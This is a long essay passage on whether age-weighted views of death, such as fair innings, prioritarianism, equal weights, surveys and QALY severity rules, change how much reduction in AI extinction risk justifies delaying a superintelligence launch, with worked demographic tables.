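The fair innings argument is a direct reply to the count of 62 million deaths a year. Many of the people who die while a launch waits have already lived a normal lifespan. A failed launch would also kill everyone who hasn't, including about two billion children. If people who have had less life have a stronger claim to more of it, extinction is worse than it appears from a plain count of deaths, and it is worth waiting longer for a smaller gain in safety.

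Nobody seems to have published a defence of this reply for AI. Bostrom sets out two versions, one based on the years people have already had and one he calls the full cup, and rejects both. The best defence therefore has to be adapted from writers on health care.

### Who dies in each case

Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* tabulates United Nations (UN) projections that put the world population at 8.30 billion in July 2026. Half of those people are younger than about 31, and only 7% are 70 or older. If an extinction killed them all, their average age at death would be 34.

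Ordinary deaths come much later in life. The Global Burden of Disease paper *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates* (GBD 2023 Demographics Collaborators, 2025) puts deaths in 2023 at 60.1 million, including 4.67 million children under five and 872,000 people between the ages of 5 and 14. For adults, we assume that the risk of dying doubles about every eight years, a common rule of thumb. The table keeps the total of 62 million deaths a year, uses the paper's figures for children and spreads the remaining deaths over older ages by that rule.

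| Age now | People | Deaths in a year of delay | Years of ordinary deaths that equal an extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | 2.00 billion | 5.5 million | 360 |
| 15 to 69 | 5.72 billion | 22.5 million | 250 |
| 70 and over | 0.58 billion | 34.0 million | 17 |
| Everyone | 8.30 billion | 62.0 million | 130 |

Extinction would kill as many people over seventy as ordinary causes kill in 17 years, but as many children as ordinary causes kill in about 360 years. This difference is the factual basis of the case for delay.

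The table also shows that about 28 million of the people who die in a year of delay, or 45%, haven't reached seventy. On a fair innings view, these deaths count against delay, and an infant who dies of malaria during the wait has as strong a claim as an infant who dies in a failed launch. The case for delay therefore works only if such deaths are too few to outweigh the reduction in extinction risk.

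### Counting the years people have already had

Bostrom first considers a version in which people who have lived longer are better off because they have had more out of life. A prioritarian would then give an 80-year-old's interests less weight than a child's, and since the old want an early launch, the best launch date would be later. Bostrom points out that this need not make prioritarians more patient overall than people who weigh everyone equally, since the poor and the sick also count as badly off.

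To show that the measure is mistaken, Bostrom describes a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with the same genetic condition, which will kill each of them at 30. There is one dose of a therapy, and whoever gets it will live to 50. The 10-year-old has lived less, so on this measure he has the stronger claim. Bostrom finds that implausible. He thinks the two claims are equally strong, or that the 20-year-old's may be stronger because she has less time left.

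Bostrom seems right about the case, but it doesn't refute the main fair innings writers. Each patient will live 30 years in total without the dose and 50 with it. Williams counted a person's whole life, past and future, so he would give two equally healthy patients the same weight. Harris would draw lots, because both will die before seventy whoever gets the dose. The square-root version of the prioritarian sum also gives a tie, since the dose adds √50 − √30, or 1.59, in either case. The measure Bostrom attacks goes wrong because it uses present age in place of the length of a whole life.

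A defender of fair innings can reply that the substitution does no harm when we choose a launch date. In a failed launch everyone dies at once, so a person's present age is the length of their whole life. The same is true, to within a few months, of people who die during a one-year delay. We can change Bostrom's case to match by supposing that both patients will die this week without the dose, which would give either of them another twenty years. The square-root sum now gives 2.31 for treating the 10-year-old and 1.85 for treating the 20-year-old. Many people who had no preference between the two in the original case would probably favour the child in this one, although the complete lives system would still give priority to the 20-year-old.

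Bostrom can answer that no child is in this position before the launch. A healthy 10-year-old in a rich country can expect to live to about 80, and ends up badly off only if the launch fails.

Oliver and Tsuchiya had a similar disagreement about whether to judge hospital patients by normal life expectancy or by what would happen without treatment. For a launch, we could rank people by their prospects beforehand, or we could rank them within each possible outcome by the lives they turn out to have had, then weight the outcomes by probability. The second method fits the fair innings argument better, because the unfairness it describes is that some lives really were short. Someone who prefers the first method can accept everything in the reply about the therapy and still deny that the child has a special claim.

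### The full cup

Bostrom's second version is about how much additional years are worth to the person who lives them. On this view, dying before about seventy is bad, but living much longer than that isn't significantly better. He compares a person to a cup that life has filled, so pouring more has no value.

Bostrom identifies four effects on timing. A successful launch becomes less valuable, because much of its benefit was extra centuries of life, though a better quality of life would still matter. The young gain priority, because they have no guarantee of reaching the seventy years that the old have already had. An early launch also becomes worse for the young, since it may make them less likely to reach seventy unless the risk is already quite low. Finally, the old have little to lose from a failure, so this added harm falls entirely on the young, which strengthens the case for putting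 them first. Bostrom concludes that someone who held this view should want a significantly later launch.

The loss of value and the added danger to the young don't depend on prioritarianism. With the death rates assumed above, a 10-year-old can expect to live about 57 of the 60 years before he turns 70. If later years are worth nothing, an immediate launch can add at most three years that count. His break-even risk, compared with never launching, is therefore 3/60, or 5%, down from 95% when all 1,400 years counted.

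A better quality of life after a launch can undo most of this. If life were twice as good, a success would give the child the equivalent of 120 present years instead of 57, and his break-even risk would rise to about 52%. Someone who accepts the full cup can therefore still favour a dangerous launch if they expect it to improve life enough. But this calculation only compares launching now with never launching. If the child can wait ten years for a safer launch, he keeps most of the improvement and avoids much of the danger.

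Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks its appeal comes largely from the illness and loneliness that now go with old age, which a successful launch might remove. He also distinguishes it from fair innings, which compares people with one another. If living to 500 became normal, a fair innings would get longer, but the cup would stay the same size. As long as seventy remains the norm, we can use either view to measure what a person loses by dying as the number of years they fall short of seventy.

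### The price of a one-year delay

We can now calculate the break-even risk cut, which is the smallest fall in extinction risk that makes a one-year delay worth its cost. Let Nₐ be the number of people of age a, Dₐ the number of them who will die in the coming year, and wₐ the weight on a death at that age. Then

break-even risk cut = (sum of Dₐ × wₐ over all ages) / (sum of Nₐ × wₐ over all ages)

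The top line is the weighted loss from waiting. The bottom line is the weighted loss from an extinction, and multiplying it by a fall in risk gives the benefit of waiting. The formula assumes that a successful launch would save everyone still alive and that a failure would kill everyone. Neither assumption has to hold exactly. If cures took five years to arrive, a one-year delay would still cause about one year's extra deaths, but they would happen later. If a failure might leave survivors, we can treat the extinction risk as the expected share of the population that dies, as Bostrom suggests.

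The formula overstates the loss from delay, because someone who dies during the delay loses only a chance of a successful launch. We therefore multiply the result by the probability that the later launch succeeds. If the risk of failure is around 20%, every figure in the next table falls by about a fifth, and if it is around 50%, by about half.

| What counts | Weighted loss from waiting a year | Weighted loss from extinction | Break-even risk cut |
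|---|---|---|---|
| Years short of seventy | 0.68 billion years | 301 billion years | 0.23 points |
| Each death under seventy equally, later deaths not at all | 28 million | 7.7 billion | 0.36 points |
| Each death equally | 62 million | 8.3 billion | 0.75 points |
| Each death, with those from seventy counting double | 96 million | 8.9 billion | 1.08 points |

If every death counts equally, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the extinction risk by at least 0.75 percentage points. Counting only years short of seventy, as in the first row, cuts that figure to less than a third of its size. The second row is closer to the view of Harris, who cared whether a person reached the threshold rather than how far short they fell. His version requires a larger reduction in risk per year of delay than the first row does, because it treats a death at 65 as seriously as a death at 5, and deaths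 at 65 are much more common.

The last row represents the opposite concern, that people with the least time left are the worst off. It uses age as a rough guide to who is close to death, which leaves out young people with fatal illnesses. If we could identify everyone who was going to die within the year and count them double, whatever their age, the figure would rise to almost 1.5 points.

The formula averages the yearly death rates of the age groups, counting each in proportion to the group's size and age weight. About 0.3% of children under 15 die in a year, 0.4% of people between 15 and 69, and 5.8% of people over seventy. The acceptable extinction risk must therefore fall between 0.3 and 5.8 percentage points, whatever weights these three groups receive. Because there are so few people over seventy, they would need far more weight than younger people to make it high. Even if each of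 them counted ten times as much as a younger person, the acceptable risk would be only about 2.7 points.

The figure for years short of seventy depends on the assumption about adult deaths. It would be 0.12 points if every adult who dies in a year were over seventy, and 0.65 if adults of all ages died at the same rate. Real death rates rise with age, so the figure lies between those limits and below the 0.75 points from counting everyone equally. The child figures are uncertain too. The study's new method raised its estimates of death rates between the ages of 5 and 14 in sub-Saharan Africa by 87% on average, compared with its previous edition. But even if deaths at those ages were twice as common worldwide as the study now estimates, the figure would rise by less than 0.02 points.

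Young children matter much more to the result. Those under five make up less than 8% of the deaths in a year of delay but 47% of the years by which people who die fall short of seventy. APP's *4.9M children aged under 5 died in 2024, says UN report* covers a report in which UN agencies say that most deaths at this age were preventable with proven, low-cost measures. It is therefore doubtful that an earlier launch would save all these children, since a new cure might not reach the families that existing ones don't reach. If it saved none of them, the cut in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay on fair innings grounds would fall to about 0.12 percentage points. Someone who favours delay on those grounds also has a strong reason to pay for the existing measures in the meantime.

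The required reductions in risk are small partly because they are based on actual deaths. The timing model in the previous section used a 2.5% annual chance of death for the average person, more than three times the real share of 0.75%. That difference can reverse a result. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, launching at once was best in the timing model. But the first year of work would cut the risk by half a percentage point, and a cut of only 0.38 points justifies a year's delay if every death counts equally and the correction for a failed launch is included. Over a much longer delay, the real death rate would rise as the people now alive grew older, so these small reductions justify only short delays.

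### When success brings 1,400 years

The three-to-one gap between counting everyone equally and counting years short of seventy comes from the cutoff at seventy. If a successful launch gives everyone about 1,400 more years, a 10-year-old and an 80-year-old who miss it each lose about 1,400 years, so without a cutoff, counting years gives almost the same answer as counting people.

The next table shows how the trade between faster AI and extinction risk changes with the age limit. The assumptions are that every year counts equally up to the limit and not at all after it, and that a successful launch would let everyone reach it.

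| Years count up to age | Break-even risk cut |
|---|---|
| 70 | 0.23 points |
| 100 | 0.39 points |
| 150 | 0.55 points |
| 200 | 0.61 points |
| 500 | 0.70 points |
| 1,400 | 0.73 points |

Most of the effect of age disappears by the time the limit reaches 200. So someone who believes the young have a stronger claim, but also thinks a 150th year of healthy life is as good as a 50th, should require nearly as much added safety for a year's delay as someone who ignores age.

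Prioritarian weights without an upper limit don't change this much. In an ordinary hospital case, the square-root sum favoured protecting a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old by nearly 12 to 1. If each would instead gain 1,400 years, the child's weighted gain is √1,410 − √10, or 34.4, and the older person's is √1,480 − √80, or 29.5, so the child's advantage is only about 16%. When the square root is applied to the whole population, faster AI is worth 0.70 points of extinction risk, compared with 0.75 when everyone counts equally.

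This is a serious problem for the case for delay. Many people agree that those who have had less should come first, but when the possible gains are this large, that idea changes the answer very little unless the curve bends very sharply. The large reduction comes from the further claim that life beyond about seventy adds little, or that nobody is owed it. Harris claimed only that nobody is owed it, so he could say that the 80-year-old loses 1,400 valuable years by missing the launch but has no complaint of unfairness. A defender of delay probably has to take this position, and then explain why a loss of that size should count for nothing against someone else's claim to a normal lifespan.

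The explanation is easier to accept for small gains. Most people would understand if a hospital refused an 80-year-old a few more months so that a child could grow up. A government would need a much stronger argument to refuse her another thousand healthy years to make a child very slightly more likely to reach seventy. A less extreme version of the view could give years after seventy some weight, but less than the first seventy, which would put the figure between 0.23 and 0.75 points.

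### A slowdown of a year or two

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for an extra year or two. The three main weightings let us calculate how much safety that time would have to provide. Two years would have to provide roughly twice as much as one. The last two columns give the starting risk above which the first year of delay is worthwhile, for two rates of safety progress and after correcting for a failed launch.

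| Weighting | One year | Two years | Worthwhile above this risk if it falls by 10% a year | Worthwhile above this risk if it falls by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years short of seventy | 0.23 points | 0.45 points | 2.2% | 19% |
| Each death equally | 0.75 points | 1.5 points | 7.0% | 43% |
| Deaths from seventy count double | 1.08 points | 2.2 points | 9.8% | 52% |

With fast progress, age weights decide the matter only for people who put the extinction risk between about 2% and 10%. Above that range, a year's delay is worth accepting on all three weightings, and below it on none. If the risk is 5%, a year of work removes half a percentage point, which is enough to justify the delay on the fair innings view but not on the other two. With slow progress the disputed range is much wider, from 19% to 52%, so the dispute about age matters most when people expect extra time to achieve little.

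A US or Chinese government that counted only its own citizens would probably ask for more safety in return for each year of delay. According to Visic, people aged 65 and over make up 10.6% of the world's population, but 18.8% in the United States and 15.1% in China. In Nigeria, where the median age is about 18, they make up 3.1%. The countries that lead in AI therefore have more to lose from waiting, relative to their size, than many countries that have no say in the launch date.

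All these figures refer to the net fall in risk, and a slowdown can also raise the risk. Bostrom lists several ways it could do so. Work might move to less careful developers or secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that AI advanced in a sudden and more dangerous jump once the pause ended. A pause that came too early might also make people less willing to accept one later, when it would do more good.

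The fair innings view is more sensitive to such failures than the others because it gives extinction more weight. Before the correction for a failed launch, one percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to 4.4 years of delay on this view, compared with 1.3 years when every death counts equally and 11 months when deaths at seventy or older count double. So if a badly designed slowdown raised the extinction risk by one point, someone who weights lives by fair innings should object to it more strongly than someone who wants to hurry for the sake of the old.

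## The case for giving every life the same weight

Many people think that age should not affect how much a death counts. They argue that anyone who wants to go on living loses everything by dying, whether they are 10 or 80. On this view, a year's delay has to cut the extinction risk by about 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is more than the fair innings view requires.

### Harris's argument against ageism

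Harris starts from this view, which he calls the anti-ageist argument. He imagines a dialysis unit with one free place and two patients, a friendless 70-year-old widower and a 40-year-old mother of three with a husband and a career. Many people would treat the mother because she probably has longer to live, her life may be fuller, and other people depend on her. These reasons don't count under Harris's argument, which holds that cutting a life short is wrong because it frustrates the person's wish to go on living. The widower may have that wish as strongly as the mother.

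Suppose a man with cancer learns that he has about six months to live and is then hurt in an accident. The rescuers can't save everyone, and they leave him behind because they know about his cancer. Harris calls this a double injustice, since the man's first misfortune becomes the reason for the second. A dying 80-year-old could make a similar complaint about a planner who postpones an AI launch and gives her death little weight because she had little time left.

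Harris admits that the argument has awkward results. If one dialysis patient would live for six months and the other for ten years, it requires a lottery between them, though many people would choose the patient with ten years. But counting years has awkward results too. If we count years only up to age seventy, a 15-year-old has 55 left and two 45-year-olds have 50 between them, so a planner who adds up years would save the 15-year-old and let both 45-year-olds die.

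If a successful AI launch made lives very long, most of the difficulty with equal weights would disappear. The dialysis case is awkward because one patient would gain many more years than the other, but a child and an 80-year-old who died before such a launch would lose almost the same number of years.

### Shares of life

Some critics doubt that a "fair share of life" means anything definite. Rivlin's *Why the fair innings argument is not persuasive* (2000) examines six issues the argument raises and concludes that it should not be used to deny treatment to elderly patients or to ration health care by age. Daily Philosophy's *What Is a Fair Share of Life?* draws on Rivlin's ideas to make a popular version of the case. Unlike equal pieces of cake, years of life can't be given away, and it isn't clear that a year of childhood equals a year of old age.

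The article also questions whether older people have had more out of life. It describes a man of 90 who lived through ten years of war and ten of poverty, worked hard for fifty years and then spent decades alone as a widower. A lucky 20-year-old may already have had more fun. The old man has also probably contributed forty years of taxes towards the ventilator, while the student has contributed almost nothing.

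The point about taxes depends on having a ventilator to share out, so it has little bearing on extinction. The point about enjoyment is stronger, but it counts against using age as a measure of how good a life has been, and a prioritarian can accept that. The formula that Adler and colleagues use in *Fair innings?* is based on well-being over a whole life, so it could put a miserable 90-year-old before a contented 50-year-old, but it is still far from giving everyone the same weight.

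*Healthcare Priorities* collects similar objections about social injustice. The philosopher Christine Overall argues that many older people have also missed the good things in life, because of racism, sexism and discrimination against disabled people. Ian Dey and Neil Fraser ask why we should look only at age when sex, class and disability also affect how well a life goes. Luis Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Cornelius Ewuoso call age-based triage a form of "racism without racists", because it systematically disadvantages black patients.

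These objections matter most when a doctor has to judge an individual. If a doctor wrongly assumes that the widower has had a good life, the widower will die because of that mistake. A launch date applies to everybody at once, so whoever sets it only needs to be right about people of each age on average. But a planner who looked only at averages for each age would miss the kind of disadvantage that Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Ewuoso describe.

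### Everyone passes through every age

The usual answer to the charge of ageism, given by Daniels, is that everyone passes through every age. *Systemising triage*, which compares hospital guidelines from the COVID-19 pandemic, cites Persad and his co-authors for the same point.

This answer rests on the idea that we should judge fairness over a whole life, which *Justice and the Elderly* calls the "complete lives view". A compulsory retirement age, for example, opens up jobs for younger people. If everyone can benefit from these vacancies when they are young, and everyone has to retire at the same age, we can't immediately object that the rule treats the old unfairly.

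The test seems too easy to pass, though. A country that left everyone over seventy cold and hungry would also treat people equally over their whole lives, as long as it did the same to every generation. Most of us would still think it wronged its old people.

The reply is even weaker for a launch, because a child who dies in a failed launch never becomes old. It is still true that the 80-year-old has already been 20 and the child hasn't, but this only restates the fair innings argument, so it won't persuade anyone who has rejected it.

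Wagland finds two arguments in Callahan and warns against conflating them. Callahan sometimes seems to argue that old people have had their fair share of resources, and sometimes that medicine should stop resisting death once a person has lived out a natural life span. Only the second argument can apply to an AI launch date, because setting one doesn't ration medicine.

*Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* gives a better answer to the charge of ageism. On this account, fair innings principles depend on the age at which a patient would die without treatment, and the patient's present age matters only as evidence of that. We have reason to give a 40-year-old five more years rather than give a 70-year-old six, because the 40-year-old will otherwise have had less life. The article quotes Klemens Kappel and Peter Sandøe, who compare extending the lives of the old instead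 of the young to "giving money to the rich instead of the poor".

That deals with the accusation of prejudice, but it doesn't answer Harris. A rich man who loses a hundred dollars still has the rest of his money, whereas an old man who dies has nothing left. So the disagreement is about whether the years a person has already had can make up for losing all the years still to come.

### What people choose in surveys

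Harris claims that we do not normally think it better to save a 15-year-old than a 45-year-old when we can't save both. Surveys suggest he was wrong, at least for larger age gaps. For *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994), Cropper, Aydede and Portney interviewed more than 3,000 American households by telephone in 1990 and 1991, and used about 1,300 answers in their analysis of age. The interviewers described two medical programmes that cost the same and said there was money for only one. In the national survey, one programme would save 200 people from diseases that kill 20-year-olds or, in some interviews, 40-year-olds. The other would save a number of 60-year-olds that varied between interviews.

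| 60-year-olds whom the other programme would save | Chose to save 200 people aged 20 | Chose to save 200 people aged 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 92% |
| 250 | 84% | 89% |
| 600 | 86% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 56% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 48% | 39% |
| 6,000 | 40% | 40% |

A respondent who gave every life the same weight would have chosen to save 250 people aged 60 over 200 people aged 20, but only about one in six did. The median respondent judged saving one 20-year-old to be as good as saving seven or eight 60-year-olds. The difference in remaining years of life can't account for a ratio that high. By the researchers' figures, saving 600 people aged 60 would add more years of life than saving 200 people aged 20, so counting years would give a ratio of about three to one. Four in ten respondents chose to save 200 people aged 40, who would gain 7,600 years in total, over 6,000 people aged 60, who would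 gain 120,000.

Respondents' own ages made no difference to the ratio, so the preference for the young did not come from young respondents favouring their own age group. Men and people with college degrees favoured the young more strongly.

The pattern doesn't fit fair innings very well either. A 60-year-old hasn't reached seventy, so Harris's threshold would give all three ages an equal chance. A rule that always put the younger person first would rank 20-year-olds well above 40-year-olds, but people treated the two almost alike. A curve fitted to the answers peaked at age 28. The researchers suggest that people may want to protect parents of young children.

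Swedish respondents gave more extreme answers. *Age in the Time of COVID-19* cites a study in which they were willing, on average, to sacrifice thirty-five 70-year-olds to save one 30-year-old. Counting remaining years of life, at ordinary life expectancies, would give a ratio of three or four to one. The study is probably *Is the valuation of a QALY gained independent of age?* (Johannesson and Johansson, 1997), which tested whether people value a healthy year equally at every age.

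*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) reports the largest collection of answers, about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players of an online game chose whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Sparing the young was one of the three strongest preferences, along with sparing humans over animals and more lives over fewer. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mainly Asian and Middle Eastern countries and stronger in a group that included much of Latin America. The players were volunteers, mostly men in their twenties and thirties, so the totals don't represent the world's population. The researchers also note that a German government ethics commission had already ruled out choosing between crash victims by age.

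### Where the findings conflict

People sometimes reject a rule when discussing principles, even though their survey choices seem to follow it. Participants in *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?*, a study in which members of the public debated the question together, strongly opposed fair innings throughout. They called it arbitrary and unfair, and some said that older people have just as much to give to society. They were equally opposed to giving priority to people whose life projects lie ahead of them, because many people bloom late or begin new projects when they retire.

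Discussion doesn't always have this effect. *Access to novel drugs and therapeutics for children and youth* reports that citizens' panels on public funding for children's medicines overwhelmingly put children before adults. One panellist said that children have a right to as much time on Earth as anybody else, which is close to the fair innings argument in its original form. So what people are asked about probably matters as much as how they are asked. Someone can want to give children a chance to grow up without ranking a 45-year-old above a 65-year-old.

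Even how ages rank among the young is uncertain. *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol*, the plan for a study that compares thirteen ages from one month to 24 years, cites a review of earlier surveys. People in those surveys gave primary school children more weight than either very young children or adolescents, which is hard to reconcile with a peak at age 28.

*Value judgment of health interventions from different perspectives* cites studies of hypothetical choices in which people's preferences were closest to fair innings, followed by a rule based on the share of remaining life that an illness takes away, and then by the severity of the illness. The evidence as a whole suggests that most people give the young some priority when choosing between patients. But it supports no particular weight, because the ratios range from about seven to thirty-five and the answers depend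 on which ages are compared.

Professional bodies disagreed during the pandemic as well. According to *Systemising triage*, the intensive care society of Australia and New Zealand put younger patients first when their clinical priority was similar, because they had lived through fewer stages of life. The Canadian Medical Association suggested something similar, and Pakistan's bioethics committee set out five age ranges for the comparison. Belgium's bioethics committee and Spain's health ministry rejected the idea, which the Spanish ministry called a violation of equal human dignity. *Age in the Time of COVID-19* adds that the American Geriatrics Society opposed using age to exclude anyone from care.

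The philosopher Nancy Jecker goes further than any of these bodies. She rejects age criteria that a hospital applies openly, such as fair innings, and also those that enter indirectly when it counts QALYs or future years of life. Her view would cast doubt even on the simple sum of years with which this literature began.

These disagreements matter less for the pace of AI than the ratios suggest. If we take the Swedish figure and give every death from age seventy upwards one thirty-fifth of the weight of a younger death, the cut in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay falls from 0.75 percentage points to 0.37. A weight that most people would consider extreme only halves the requirement, because about 28 million of the people who die each year are under seventy and still count in full. The requirement would fall further if people in their fifties and sixties also counted for less.

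### The senior death discount

Governments often have to compare deaths at different ages when they decide how much to spend on safety. Many use the value of a statistical life, which they calculate from what people would pay for a small cut in their own risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk, the value of a statistical life is $7 million, the total they would pay to prevent one expected death.

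In 2002 the US Environmental Protection Agency published an analysis of a plan to reduce air pollution from power stations. Air pollution mostly kills older people. In an alternative calculation, the agency valued the life of someone over seventy at $2.3 million and a younger person's at $3.7 million, a reduction of 37%. Critics called this the "senior death discount". After groups representing older Americans protested, the agency's head, Christine Todd Whitman, announced in May 2003 that it would stop using the adjustment.

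The same discount would have made little difference to a launch date. If deaths at seventy or older counted 37% less, a year's delay would need to cut extinction risk by 0.61 percentage points to be worthwhile, compared with 0.75 if all deaths counted equally.

The evidence for such a discount was never strong. In *Adjusting the Value of a Statistical Life for Age and Cohort Effects* (2008), Joseph Aldy and Kip Viscusi estimated the value of a statistical life from the extra wages that Americans earn in dangerous jobs, and found that it rises through early adulthood, peaks in middle age and then falls. In *Does the value of a statistical life vary with age and health status?* (2004), Anna Alberini, Maureen Cropper and colleagues surveyed people in the United States and Canada and found only weak signs of a decline, and only from the age of seventy.

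Johannesson, Johansson and Löfgren note that earlier studies in Sweden indicated that people would pay little for a better chance of surviving at an advanced age. *Measuring the Value of Mortality Risk Reductions in Turkey* describes the international findings as mixed. Its own survey covered three areas and found in each that older people placed a lower value on reducing their risk of death than people in their thirties did. In two of the areas, the calculated value was negative for some groups over 55. Taken literally, this result means that these people regarded a cut in their own risk of dying as a bad thing. It seems more likely that the survey failed to capture how much they wanted to live.

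A deeper problem with using these figures to rank lives is that they rise with income. Adler and colleagues show that the figures give no general priority to the young. A 45-year-old may be willing to pay more than a 20-year-old because she earns more, but her higher income is a poor reason to give her death more weight in a decision about everybody's survival.

### Severity rules and extinction

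Some European health systems give more weight to a healthy year when the patient's illness is severe. They measure severity by how many healthy years the patient is expected to lose to the illness. This loss is the absolute shortfall, and dividing it by the healthy years expected without the illness gives the proportional shortfall. A person who could have expected 40 more healthy years but will get 10 has an absolute shortfall of 30 years and a proportional shortfall of 75%.

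Norway uses absolute shortfall. In 2015, a government expert group proposed six levels of severity. A QALY would count three times as much at the highest level, a loss of 20 healthy years or more, as at the lowest. The Netherlands uses proportional shortfall. Its National Health Care Institute set limits of €20,000, €50,000 and €80,000 per QALY for mild, moderate and serious losses, and the highest limit applies when a patient loses more than about 70% of their remaining healthy years.

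The English system uses both absolute and proportional shortfall. Under a rule that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) adopted in 2022, a QALY is multiplied by 1.2 when the absolute shortfall is at least 12 years or the proportional shortfall is at least 85%. The multiplier rises to 1.7 at 18 years or 95%. If the two measures give different weights, the higher one applies.

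We can work out what each body's rule would imply about an extinction, though none of these bodies designed its rule for that case. The table assumes every remaining year of life is healthy and compares a failed launch with life without advanced AI.

| Rule | A 10-year-old who loses 70 years | An 80-year-old who loses 9 years |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute shortfall | 70 years | 9 years |
| Proportional shortfall | 100% | 100% |
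| Weight per QALY in the Norwegian proposal | 3 | 1.8 |
| Dutch limit per QALY | €80,000 | €80,000 |
| Weight per QALY in England | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Absolute shortfall ranks the child first, while proportional shortfall ranks everyone equally because everyone loses all the time they have left. In England, the 80-year-old's loss of nine years would get no extra weight under the absolute measure, but the proportional measure would give it the same weight as the child's loss.

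Proportional shortfall is therefore the closest measure in health policy to Harris's idea that each person loses the same thing, the rest of their life. An 80-year-old who dies of a heart attack during a delay loses 100% of her remaining years, just as she would in a failed launch. If we weigh deaths by that share alone, each death counts equally, whichever way it happens.

The Dutch and English rules don't go that far, because they weight each QALY and then add them up. At a weight of 1.7, the child's 70 years come to 119 and the older person's nine come to about 15. So even when the two cases are equally severe, the child's total is much higher because he has more years to lose.

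These results change if we compare a failed launch with a successful one. Both people then miss about 1,400 years, both far exceed the 20-year mark, and the Norwegian proposal gives them the same weight. Absolute shortfall favours the young only if we measure the loss against an ordinary lifespan. Anyone who uses it to argue for delay has to explain why an ordinary lifespan is the right comparison when a launch is meant to lengthen lives.

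### From choosing patients to choosing a risk

The surveys and triage rules concern cases in which some people will live and others will die. Harris allows the fair innings argument a role only in such cases, and he thinks the anti-ageist argument should apply everywhere else. Choosing a launch date comes close to his exception, since people will die during any delay. But it doesn't clearly fit, because an early launch might succeed and save nearly everyone.

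*General Public Preferences for Allocating Scarce Medical Resources During COVID-19* notes that hospitals could treat COVID-19 patients equally only when their prognosis was similar, because the death rate varied so much with age. In a launch, the prognosis hardly depends on age, apart from the chance of dying while waiting, so equal weights are easier to defend there than in a COVID-19 ward.

The survey answers are also relevant here only if the reasons behind them still apply when the choice is about AI and extinction. If Americans wanted to save people of about 28 because they are raising children, that reason doesn't apply in an extinction, and neither does the one behind the DALY weights. If they thought a 60-year-old had little life left to gain, the prospect of another 1,400 years should change their minds. The belief that it is worse to die after a short life does still apply, but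 the surveys don't show how much of the preference for the young comes from it.

Cropper and colleagues found that expectations about technology also affected how people weigh present and future lives. Their median respondent valued saving one person today as much as saving 2.3 people in five years. In the Washington part of the survey, 31% of those who always chose to save lives today said technology would provide other ways to save people in the future. We can't assume this when deciding when to launch a superintelligent AI, because the technology expected to save those people might kill them.

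A more useful survey would describe the launch itself. Researchers could tell respondents that a year's delay will result in 62 million deaths, more than half of them among people over seventy, and ask how far the risk of human extinction would have to fall to make the delay worthwhile.

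## What each age stands to gain from growth and from longer lives

Whether a gamble on faster AI is worth taking depends on what a person could gain as well as what they could lose. People who want faster AI sometimes argue that the old should accept more extinction risk because they have less to lose, and someone with ten ordinary years left would lose fewer years than someone with sixty. But a successful launch might also give different things to people of different ages. The calculations so far have mostly assumed about 1,400 more years for everyone. If AI brings a smaller medical advance, or makes people rich without lengthening their lives, the old may have less reason to gamble than the young.

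### Four kinds of longer life

To find someone's break-even risk, we divide the years she can expect without advanced AI by the years she can expect after a successful launch, and subtract the result from one. Like Bostrom's first model, this calculation leaves out the option of waiting.

We calculated the table ourselves. Two of its rows involve changes in death rates, so they need a life table, which lists the chance of dying at each age. Our life table again assumes that the death rate doubles every eight years, and sets it at 8.7% a year at age 85. On these assumptions, an 18-year-old can expect to live about sixty more years and a 78-year-old about ten, which is close to the real figures for rich countries.

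| What a successful launch brings | Break-even risk with 60 years left | Break-even risk with 10 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Death rates halve at every age | 12% | 32% |
| Everyone gets 20 extra years | 25% | 67% |
| Ageing stops, and everyone keeps their present death rate | 98% | 52% |
| Everyone gets the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties | 96% | 99% |

If everyone gets 20 extra years, older people should accept more risk than younger people, as is usually claimed, because they gain the same number of years and have fewer to lose. If everyone instead becomes as healthy as a 20-year-old, age hardly matters, because old and young both gain so much that the years they would have lived anyway are a small part of the total.

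Halving death rates adds fewer years of life than one might expect. If the risk of dying doubles every eight years, halving it gives a person the prospects of someone eight years younger. That adds nearly eight years to the life of an 18-year-old and fewer than five to the life of a 78-year-old. The older person still has the higher break-even risk, but neither should accept the very large risks that the longest lifespans seem to justify.

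The order reverses if AI stops ageing without undoing it. An 18-year-old would keep a death rate of about 0.03% a year, which gives her about 3,800 more years. That figure is too high, because our simple life table understates accidental deaths among the young, but at the more realistic rate of 0.07% her break-even risk would still be 96%. A 78-year-old would keep a death rate of nearly 5% a year, which gives her about 21 more years. Bostrom's figures therefore depend on therapies that repair old bodies rather than only preventing further damage.

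### Growth without longer lives

Suppose that AI does nothing for health but raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. To compare the extra wealth with the loss of life, we need to know how much a year of life is worth at today's standard of living. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Charles Jones, 2023) starts from estimates that put the value of a 40-year-old American's life at about $10 million. Spread over the forty years that person has left, that is $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

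We can build that into a simple formula. Let c be a person's yearly consumption, set to 1 today, and let the value of a year of life be

6 + ln(c)

The logarithm means that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value, however rich the person already is. When c is 1, the logarithm is zero and the year is worth 6, which matches Jones's figure. If consumption grows at a constant rate g, ln(c) after t years is gt, and adding up the value of L years without any discounting gives

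6L + gL²/2

For someone with sixty years left, the total is 396 with 2% growth and 540 with 10%, so her break-even risk is 1 − 396/540, or about 27%. For someone with ten years left, the totals are 61 and 65, so her break-even risk is about 6%.

The old gain less from faster growth because they have fewer years to benefit from compounding. After ten years, consumption would be 2.7 times today's level with fast growth and 1.2 times with ordinary growth. After sixty years, it would be about 400 times today's level with fast growth and 3.3 times with ordinary growth. If AI brings wealth but no medical revolution, we should therefore expect the young to favor it more than the old do.

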